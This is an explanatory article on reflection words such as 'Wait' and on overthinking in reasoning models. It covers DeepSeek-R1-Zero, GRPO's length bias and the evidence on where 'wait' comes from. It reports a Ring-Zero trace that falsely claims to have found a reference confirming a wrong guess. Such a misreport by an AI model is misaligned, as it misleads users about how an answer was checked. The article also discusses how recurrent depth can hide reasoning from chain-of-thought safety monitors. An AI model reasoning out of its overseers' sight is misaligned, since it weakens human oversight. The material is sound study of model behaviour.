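# Overthinking and "aha moments" in reasoning models: what "Wait" and long chains of thought show

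## Reasoning models and the word "Wait"

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, usually called the chain of thought or trace, before it gives a final answer. Such models can clearly solve hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. It is much less clear what the chain of thought contributes.

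Reasoning traces are full of phrases that would signal second thoughts if a person wrote them. In the middle of a solution, the model writes "Wait", "Hmm", or "let me check that", and goes back over a step. These phrases are reflection markers, and the re-examination itself, with or without a marker, is reflection. Models also keep writing long after they have reached the answer, which researchers call overthinking. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty count markers as doubt, and that safety monitors work through traces full of them. If "Wait" is mostly a verbal habit, both the methods and the monitors rely on weaker evidence than it seems.

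A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To write each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. A model can work out only so much in one step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem, because the model writes an intermediate result, then reads it back as input and gets further than it could in one step. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation.

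A "Wait" in a trace always affects what follows, if only because it becomes part of the model's input. The next sentence is then more likely to revisit the last step than to move on, whether or not anything was wrong with that step.

### How a model learns to write traces

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Near the end of this phase, many add mid-training, a stage that uses selected data. This data often includes worked reasoning, sometimes taken from other models' reasoning traces.

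After that, there are two main methods. In fine-tuning on traces, the model learns to imitate example traces, usually ones another reasoning model wrote. If the examples contain "Wait", the model learns to write it too. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics commonly rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning that leads to it. When an attempt succeeds, training therefore reinforces a pointless "Wait" along with the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, such accidents should roughly cancel out, unless the word tends to accompany success for some other reason. This training can therefore encourage useful checking without rewarding it directly, but it can also reinforce habits that do nothing.

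Most current recipes use fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Developers can also skip the fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, an approach called zero-RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example. A "Wait" in a finished model could have entered at any of these stages, and examining the finished model alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Three measurements

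*Next-token entropy* measures how open the next token is. If the candidates have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Two invented cases:

- After "7 × 8 =", the token "56" has probability 0.98 and "54" has 0.02. Entropy: about 0.14 bits.
- After a finished step, "So" has probability 0.5, "Wait" 0.25 and "Next" 0.25. Entropy: 1.5 bits.

High entropy means that the text could continue in several ways, even if the answer is not in doubt. All three continuations in the second case might end at the same number.

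*Forced answering* tests the model's answer more directly. The experimenter cuts a trace short, adds something like "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Suppose the experimenter cuts a 1,000-token trace after 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. If the forced answer is the same every time and matches the final one, the last 800 tokens probably did not change the outcome, though they might have if the model had found a mistake. Some researchers instead use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity without interrupting the trace.

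The remaining method is to have *one model label another's text*. Traces are too long and numerous for people to read, so researchers have a second model, the judge, identify the sentences that revise an earlier step. This saves labor, but the results can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues compared two judges with a panel of human experts on 60 sentences, some from a base model and some from the same model after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the weighted share of revisions rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after. By one judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. That judge had agreed moderately well with the experts sentence by sentence, but it found far too many revisions in the base model's text. By the other judge's labels, the share rose from 1.5% to 12.9%. Sixty sentences is a small sample, but it is enough reason to doubt a trend measured by a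 judge until someone has compared it with human labels.

### What a single "Wait" can establish

Here is a short invented trace for the sum 14 + 28:

> 14 plus 20 is 34, and 34 plus 8 is 42. Wait, let me check that. 10 plus 20 is 30, 4 plus 8 is 12, and 30 plus 12 is 42. Yes, the answer is 42.

It is tempting to describe this as a model checking its work. That description runs together four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

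1. The word appears.
2. A check takes place.
3. The check could have changed the answer.
4. The check improves accuracy on average.

A text search can show whether "wait" appears, but someone has to read what follows to decide whether the model checks its work. In this trace it does, because the second calculation splits the numbers differently and reaches the total by another route. If the trace had read "Wait, let me check that. Yes, 42", it would have contained the marker but no check. A model can also re-examine a step without writing "wait", as Kou and colleagues acknowledge about their own counts.

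The trace can't show whether the check could have changed the answer. The second calculation agreed with the first, so the text would look the same whether or not a disagreement would have made any difference. To find out, an experimenter could change the first total to 43, leave "Wait, let me check that" in place, and let the model continue. If the model recalculates and gets 42, a final answer of 42 would show that the check influences the answer, while a final answer of 43 would show that it doesn't.

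Even a check that influences the final answer may not help on average, because it can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly before checking. If checking fixes 30 of the 200 wrong answers (15%) and spoils 40 of the 800 right ones (5%), accuracy still falls from 80% to 79%. For a given rate of fixing errors, the more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers that checking can spoil before it lowers accuracy.

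The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Kang and colleagues, which found that reflection in finished models mostly confirmed the existing answer and rarely changed it. The analysis also found that including reflective traces in the training data made the models' first attempts more accurate. If that is right, training on reflective text can be worthwhile even when the reflection a user sees doesn't change the answer.

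### Three kinds of overthinking

"Overthinking" covers at least three different failures.

The mildest form of overthinking is repeated checking after the model has reached the right answer. It confirms the result, confirms it again by another method, and then reports it. The answer is still correct, but the extra text takes time and costs users money, since companies bill for the tokens of the trace even when they do not show them.

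Sometimes the extra text spoils a right answer, as when a model reaches the correct answer, 42, but keeps reasoning and reports 43. Hu and colleagues define overthinking in roughly this sense, as redundant reasoning that degrades performance, which would exclude extra reasoning that doesn't change the answer. Papers that report "overthinking" may therefore be measuring different things.

In some traces, the model circles between candidate answers or repeats itself until it reaches a length limit. OpenAI warns developers in its documentation that a response can hit its token limit before any visible output appears, so that they pay for a trace and receive no answer. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a trace would never have ended, since a hard problem with a tight limit produces the same result.

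Stopping early saves money at little risk when the extra text wouldn't change the answer. When the extra text would replace a right answer with a wrong one, stopping early helps only if it happens before the switch, and the same rule will cut off some useful corrections. If the trace does not end, a forced stop at least produces an answer, though possibly a poor one.

### The main positions

Some researchers think markers such as "Wait" signal self-verification, and that the model writes them when its internal state reflects a possible error. Sceptics think models pick up the markers as a style from training text and reproduce them whether or not there is anything to check. Others think the explanation depends on the task and the model.

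The two views partly address different questions, so both can be true of the same model. Self-verification concerns what "wait" does, while inherited style concerns where it came from. Kou and colleagues, who argue that the word nearly always comes from training data, also found that a model writes it more often after a mistake. They gave OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, partial solutions to continue. Some were correct and others contained one planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without one.

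That ratio of almost three to one is a real signal, but how reliably a given "Wait" indicates an error also depends on how common errors are. If one passage in ten contained an error and these rates carried over, only about a quarter of the "Waits" would follow a mistake, because correct passages would far outnumber incorrect ones. The rates also differ between versions of the same model. Before reinforcement learning, they were 47.1% and 19.9%. These results support the "it depends" camp fairly well, at least for planted errors in arithmetic.

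### Whose traces outsiders can read

Nearly all of these experiments need the raw trace, and many need to alter it, so researchers turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. With such a model, a researcher can read every token, cut or edit the trace, restart it from any point, and record the model's internal activity. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that the trace format is ordinary, using the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where the trace is plain text separated from the final answer by special markers.

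OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its commercial models and offers summaries instead. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and Anthropic's newer models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it.

A summary can't be used to count "Waits", because the summarising model may drop the word or condense three rounds of checking into one clause. Outsiders can still measure length, because OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the hidden trace used. If a commercial model wrote 8,000 tokens on an easy sum, they could see the total but not whether the model was checking, looping or exploring other methods. The public depends on what the companies choose to publish about their own models for that information.

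The open evidence comes mostly from smaller models and from mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. Kou and colleagues examined reinforcement learning runs on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on English-language mathematics, and they list training at the scale of the leading laboratories as untested.

Even a complete trace may not record all of the reasoning. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, recurrent depth, runs the computation through some of the model's layers repeatedly before producing the next token. Hashim explains that such a model can do more work between tokens and has less need to write down intermediate steps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth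 of computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could not do much in one step. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

OpenAI researchers are also worried about this trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in November that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. They expected models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. As models become able to do more reasoning between tokens, the lack of a written check becomes weaker evidence that the model didn't check its work.

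## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the first reported "aha moment"

Much of the debate over "Wait" goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with a more polished version, DeepSeek-R1. The company reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and that reflection had appeared in the traces without anyone asking for it. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September. Gibney reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that other researchers were by then applying the same methods to existing models and trying them outside mathematics and coding.

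### What DeepSeek did and saw

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It gave the model problems with checkable answers and a short template with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the tags. It left any mention of reflection out of the template so that it could observe what the model did on its own.

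The January paper reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The *Nature* version reports a final figure of 77.9%. Traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek called this growth "an intrinsic development within the model" and listed reflection among the behaviors that came with it.

The "aha moment" is a passage written by an intermediate version of R1-Zero while trying to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

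This problem is worth rechecking because squaring creates false solutions. For $a=3$, squaring leads to a fourth-degree equation with four real solutions that add up to 0, but only $x=1$ satisfies the original equation, so the right answer is 1. In the excerpt that DeepSeek printed, the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, just as the first one did, and the text stops before any answer. The excerpt includes the marker and the start of a re-examination, but a reader can't tell whether the re-examination changed the result.

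### A count of ten words

DeepSeek added more systematic evidence in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Three experts each listed reflective words, then merged their lists into a set of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words in the model's output rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" itself was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

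These are raw counts, and the traces were also getting longer. A trace that becomes eight times as long with the same mix of words will contain eight times as many "buts". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the growth on 500 mathematics questions. Average length rose about eightfold from the base model to R1-Zero, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct answers and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. DeepSeek may have counted its words on different questions, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. Still, a five- to sevenfold rise in the word counts is roughly what longer text alone would produce.

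Longer responses can't so easily explain the rise of "wait", which the model hardly used at first. In the supplement, DeepSeek treats the late spikes in the word's use as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. The spikes could also be an effect of a higher length limit. DeepSeek reports in the revised paper that it doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and that both length and accuracy then jumped.

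### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's reward did not depend on reflection, but whether reinforcement learning created the behavior is disputed. A simple way to find out is to give a base model the same kind of problem and read what it writes.

Within weeks of the release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several small base models in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, generating 40,000 responses from each to 500 competition problems. Models from the Qwen family, Microsoft's Rho-Math and DeepSeek-Math all wrote phrases such as "recheck" or "let's think again" without any reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote none, though the group found some in Llama models in a later count.

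None of these was the model DeepSeek had started from, so in March the group also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base. Like the others, it already produced reflective text, including "Aha!" in a trigonometry problem and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in a question about Pascal's triangle. Liu and colleagues found such text more often in R1-Zero.

Their counting method was stricter than DeepSeek's. They counted a question only if at least one of its eight responses passed both a search for unambiguous phrases and a check by a judge model. They left "wait" out of the search because it had produced too many false alarms. Even "check again" could mislead, as when it was a step in a procedure (increase $k$ and check again). The published counts therefore don't show how often the base model wrote "wait", and they are compatible with DeepSeek's finding that the word was rare early in training. DeepSeek's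 supplement gives one reason to expect some kind of reflective text from the base model, which is that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI models and a good deal of worked reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found four patterns of reflection in a Qwen base model: it confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong one, changed a right answer to a wrong one, or repeated without reaching a valid answer. They call the last two superficial. They also report that most reflective phrases from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, occurred in responses that ended up wrong. This is weak evidence that reflection was unhelpful, because the model was usually wrong anyway. With the same template, it scored 33% on a standard test drawn from similar problems, so phrases placed at random would also have appeared mostly in wrong responses.

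The same study suggests that reinforcement learning turned retries that had been mostly useless into retries that sometimes worked. The group trained a Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong but properly formatted one earned 0.1. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to stop in time and use the right format, and its responses got shorter. After that, it began to retry more often and find more solutions, and its responses got longer.

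Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, provide the best evidence on why the starting point matters, because they varied it. They trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles. Both scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of them and Llama about 30%. Before any training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama.

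The group then fine-tuned Llama on example traces full of such behavior before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did equally well when every example trace ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on empty traces, or on traces padded with placeholder tokens to the same length, left it at roughly 30 to 35%. So the improvement here came from the pattern of checking and backtracking, not from the length or correctness of the examples. Gandhi and colleagues explain that if a model almost never checks its work, reinforcement learning has very little checking to strengthen.

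They also noticed that early in training, Qwen would write out comments on its attempts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tended to drop these comments and try one combination after another until it hit the target. A count of reflective words would have fallen, even though the model was still searching and getting better at the game.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked earlier in training, testing 40 partly pre-trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on six sets of problems. The researchers gave the model a flawed solution, added "Wait," and let it continue. The model recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and problem set when the researchers had planted the flaw, and in 154 when the flawed solution was its own.

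"At least once" is a low bar, since some of the sets contain thousands of problems. The rise in accuracy with more pre-training is more informative, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power. But the researchers supplied the "Wait,", so the experiment shows that a base model can make use of a prompt to reconsider. It does not show that the model would reconsider unprompted. The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection, even when the text contained no acknowledgment of an error.

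DeepSeek's claim holds in a narrower form. Some reflection was already present before reinforcement learning, which made it much more common in absolute terms and probably more useful in small models. But more reflection doesn't guarantee better answers. On nearly half of the questions that Liu and colleagues examined, R1-Zero's reflective responses were no more accurate than its other ones.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

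DeepSeek took the growing traces to mean that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues proposed that the growth came from the arithmetic of the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second neural network to estimate how well an attempt is going, whereas GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. Each answer $o_i$ gets a reward $r_i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns the reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how the answer compares with its group:

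$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyzed, it does this by maximizing the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

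Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer, and clipping limits how far one update can go. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has weight $A_i/|o_i|$, apart from the shared factor $1/G$.

Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

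| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |

Each token in a wrong 4,000-token answer receives a quarter of the penalty that a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer does. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so the model's wrong answers grow longer. Among right answers, training favors shorter ones.

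The net effect depends on how often the model is right. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper does not make this point, but *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that high accuracy pushes responses to get shorter and low accuracy pushes them to get longer. It judges the effect in GRPO to be minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers usually balance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), however, reports an experiment in which training on right and wrong answers together gave longer outputs than training on right answers alone. The experiment used a simpler training method with a similar bias.

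Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), divides by a constant instead of by length, so a token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gave extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. In a group of 16 answers with one success, it made a given difference in reward count about twice as much as in a group of 16 with eight successes.

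They trained the same small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO avoided this runaway growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well as the other. Dr. GRPO has since become a standard option, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, lists it among the named fixes for GRPO.

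Liu and colleagues found the same problem in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined. PPO is the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, and its formula doesn't divide by response length, but all five implementations did. Many early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero therefore had the same bias, whichever of the two algorithms they used.

The length bias looks well established in the small replications, but on current evidence it seems to have been a secondary factor in the growth of R1-Zero's responses. DeepSeek's published formula for R1-Zero doesn't divide by length, though the code may have differed. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. If the bias had driven the growth, that ratio should have risen, and right answers should not have become eight times as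 long. The comparison leaves out responses that hit the length limit, so it may miss some very long wrong answers.

DeepSeek mentions a different effect of the algorithm in its supplement. PPO usually penalizes the model at each token for drifting from its starting point, and these penalties add up over a long response. GRPO handles the drift separately, in a way that doesn't discourage long responses. So even without the bias, the choice of algorithm affected how long the traces could get.

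### Ring-Zero: the same experiment at a trillion parameters

In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported zero-RL on a base model with a trillion parameters. The team, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, again rewarded only correct answers and proper format. The first stage of training brought the model to 84.2% on AIME 2026. They describe five behaviors that emerged without supervision, including self-verification and humanlike asides such as "brain fart" and "wing it". Their smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, had needed a hand-designed reward to verify its work and structure its traces, so they attribute the difference to scale.

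The evidence for emergence consists of sample traces. Tang and colleagues give no rates for the five behaviors and no count for the base model before training, the comparison that had complicated DeepSeek's claim a year earlier. They suspect that the asides come from internet forums in the pre-training data. They also write that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond what pre-training supplied, which is close to the view of DeepSeek's critics.

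Their example of self-verification is a problem about the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank. Near the end, under a heading for a final check, the model writes "Wait", restates an earlier integral, and declares it correct. The check doesn't change the answer, which is correct.

Tang and colleagues present a second, more troubling example as a case of "context anxiety", their name for guessing when the model seems to be running out of room. The problem asks how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. The model wrongly guesses 20, then appears to check its answer, writing that it has "found a reference to a similar problem" and confirming the guess. The paper describes no search tool that could have found one. The correct count is 110, since any horizontal line, any vertical line and the diagonal form a triangle unless they all meet at one point ($11\times 11-11$).

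The team also measured unproductive growth in response length, which they call "length inertia". As training went on, responses got longer even for simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward.

Their results on the training formula were the opposite of Liu and colleagues'. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, dividing by length kept responses about the same length, and omitting the division made them longer. Accuracy may explain part of the conflict, because dividing by length favors short responses in a model that is mostly right and long ones in a model that is mostly wrong. The two teams also used different rules for limiting updates. Neither team ran the experiment that would separate these explanations.

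To shorten the long traces, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct trace for each problem, had the model identify and remove redundant passages, including repeated verification, and fine-tuned the original base model on what was left. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. Some of that gain may come from training only on correct solutions, but the model evidently didn't need all the checking it had learned to write.

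## Where "wait" comes from

The dispute over R1-Zero centered on what a base model writes before reinforcement learning begins. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues took up that question for the single word "wait". They looked for it in 120 released models and, where developers had published intermediate versions, at successive stages of training. They concluded that models pick up the word from training text, that reinforcement learning almost never introduces it, and that the later effect of reinforcement learning on the word depends on the training recipe.

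### Counting "wait" in 120 models

The models solved problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition questions, and a program searched their output for "wait" in any spelling. Kou and colleagues report occurrences per 1,000 tokens because raw counts, such as DeepSeek's, tend to rise with the length of the trace. They treat the word as absent if it appears less than once per 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000). The median model fine-tuned on traces wrote "wait" 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 280 tokens.

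Their main test covers 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked "wait". They counted a run as acquiring the word if the finished model reached 0.05 and the increase was too large to be sampling noise. Only one run met both conditions, although accuracy across the 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. They excluded released models that scored less than half their published accuracy when they tested them, or that hit the length limit on a fifth of their responses. They adopted this rule after some models had scored badly, but including the excluded models would only change the result from 1 of 18 to 1 of 23.

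In the most extreme case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's score rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The prompt accounts for some of that rise, since the same base model scored 35.8% with a different prompt, but a large gain remains. "Hmm" and "hold on" did not replace "wait" either. In one of the group's own runs, "however" made up more than 99% of the sentence openers that were on its list of reflective phrases. DeepSeek's list of ten words included "however", so the two counts could give different impressions of the same model.

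Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on traces, starting from a base that did not write "wait", and 13 of the 14 wrote it. The exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, more often opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps". It still wrote "wait" about 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, so the figure of 13 depends on a stricter threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.05 for both groups would give 1 of 18 against 14 of 14, and a threshold of 0.5 for both would give 0 of 18 against 13 of 14.

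These models differ in many ways besides their training method, so it helps to compare models built on the same base. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 920 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and compared the resulting model with released zero-RL models built on the same base. The fine-tuned model used "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" much as R1 does, while the base and the zero-RL models hardly used them. The fine-tuned model also scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, against 50.6% for the best zero-RL model, but the 920 solutions contained R1's methods as well as its vocabulary, so the higher score can't be attributed to the vocabulary alone.

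Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, which probably explains most of this. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. If GRPO samples 16 answers of 1,000 tokens to each question, the word would turn up about once every 27 questions, so training would have very little to reinforce.

### The run that did acquire the word

The one exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on the same base, Qwen3-4B-Base. It writes "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." When Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings and random seeds, the rate stayed between 0.14 and 0.37.

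Neither the base nor the recipe alone seems to explain it. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. The group's own GRPO run on the 4B base reached 0.08 partway through and fell back to 0.03. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base, because Qwen's developers describe a pre-training stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text. That explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because one could say the same of any base that later acquired the word.

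The larger gap in the evidence is model size, since R1-Zero is about twenty times the size of the largest model in the 18 runs. DeepSeek reported that "wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's early output and common later on, which looks more unusual than typical.

The trillion-parameter model of Tang and colleagues also wrote "Wait", and its training algorithm may have contributed. Standard clipping stops updating a token once its probability has moved too far in one round. Tang and colleagues kept every token in the update to amplify reasoning tokens that the base model rarely writes. A very large model trained this way might learn to write a word that a small model trained with ordinary GRPO would not, but nobody has compared the two.

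### OLMo-3, stage by stage

The best view of the word's arrival comes from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, since its developers released both the intermediate versions and the training data. Kou and colleagues measured the following rates:

| Stage | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
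| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The rate rose a hundredfold in mid-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list the data for that stage. About 8% of its 100 billion tokens were reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' models. The developers included them to prepare the model for later training. Some of the data specifically targeted backtracking and self-evaluation, and the developers cite as part of their motivation the work of Gandhi and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning needs some checking to build on.

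The timing fits well with the traces being the source of "wait", but it doesn't isolate their effect. Before mid-training, the model solved almost none of the problems, so it had few real solutions in which to write "wait". Mid-training changed that and other things at the same time. A panel of experts also judged 2 of 27 occurrences from before mid-training to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after it. The later share, 56%, was below the 75% that Kou and colleagues had set in advance for describing the word as reflective after mid-training.

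A decisive test would be to repeat mid-training without the traces and count "wait" again. Ettinger and colleagues did something close to this when they applied zero-RL to two early versions with different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning data did not write longer responses during training, and it did not learn to backtrack or verify its answers. They tracked behavior rather than the word, but the result also suggests that "wait" comes from the traces. So does the low rate of "wait" in OLMo-2, the previous generation. Its 7B base wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and its fine-tuned descendants practically never wrote it.

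Zero-RL then made the word more frequent and changed how it was used. The rate peaked at 17.0 before settling near 12.7. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and the share that continued a chain such as "Wait, wait" rose from about 12% to 21%. Sentences that opened with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. In one problem that the model solved both before and after training, the count rose from 10 to 36, though the trace was only about a quarter longer. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value without questioning it.

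Kou and colleagues compare this to grammaticalization, the process by which a common phrase loses some of its original meaning and becomes a grammatical tool, as "going to" did when it came to mark the future. The comparison describes the worn-down form well but predicted little else. The group registered six predictions in advance, of which three failed, one had an inconclusive test, and two were not tested.

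Whether and how much the rate rose depended on the training recipe. MiMo, another model whose base already used the word, went from 4.95 to 6.62 under zero-RL. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO recipe from the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, while the released OLMo-3 run had reached 1.58 times at the same point. Their recipe had no KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. The missing penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the developers' report, *MiMo* (2025), describes dropping it too, and MiMo's rate rose. In versions of OLMo-3 first fine-tuned on traces, reinforcement learning barely changed the rate.

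Even the figure of 12.7 applies only to one set of conditions. When sampling was less random, the same model wrote 76.5 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, but 29% of its responses hit the length limit, so repetition probably inflated the rate. On science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro test, it wrote only 0.22 per 1,000 tokens. The prompt for that test includes worked examples, and the model may have copied their style.

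Zero-RL experiments may soon lack base models that don't already write "wait". All four Qwen3.5 base models the group tested wrote it, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96.

### Planting "Wait" and watching it disappear

Kou and colleagues also trained a model to use "Wait" when it hadn't before, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 short, correct solutions in which sentences opened with the word. This brought its rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. They then applied GRPO, expecting the word to become more common. After 400 steps, it did not appear once in about three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

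Response length was an obvious possible cause. Before reinforcement learning, 48.4% of responses hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training favored short answers. Average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. The group therefore repeated the experiment with an 8,192-token limit. About 23% of responses still hit the limit at the start, but among those that finished, the rate fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

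Other versions of the experiment replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same solutions. Under the shorter limit, reinforcement learning also cut the rate of "Next" to 12% of its original level. Under the longer limit, the "Next" model finished with 66.6% accuracy and no "waits", so the improvement did not depend on the word.

This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning preserves any habit that appears in successful answers. It is weaker evidence about a "wait" that leads to a useful check. If the solutions worked just as well with "Next,", the planted "Wait," probably did little more than open sentences. OLMo-3, by contrast, had learned the word from billions of tokens of traces, many of which contained real backtracking, and the released recipe multiplied its use.

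### The injected-error test

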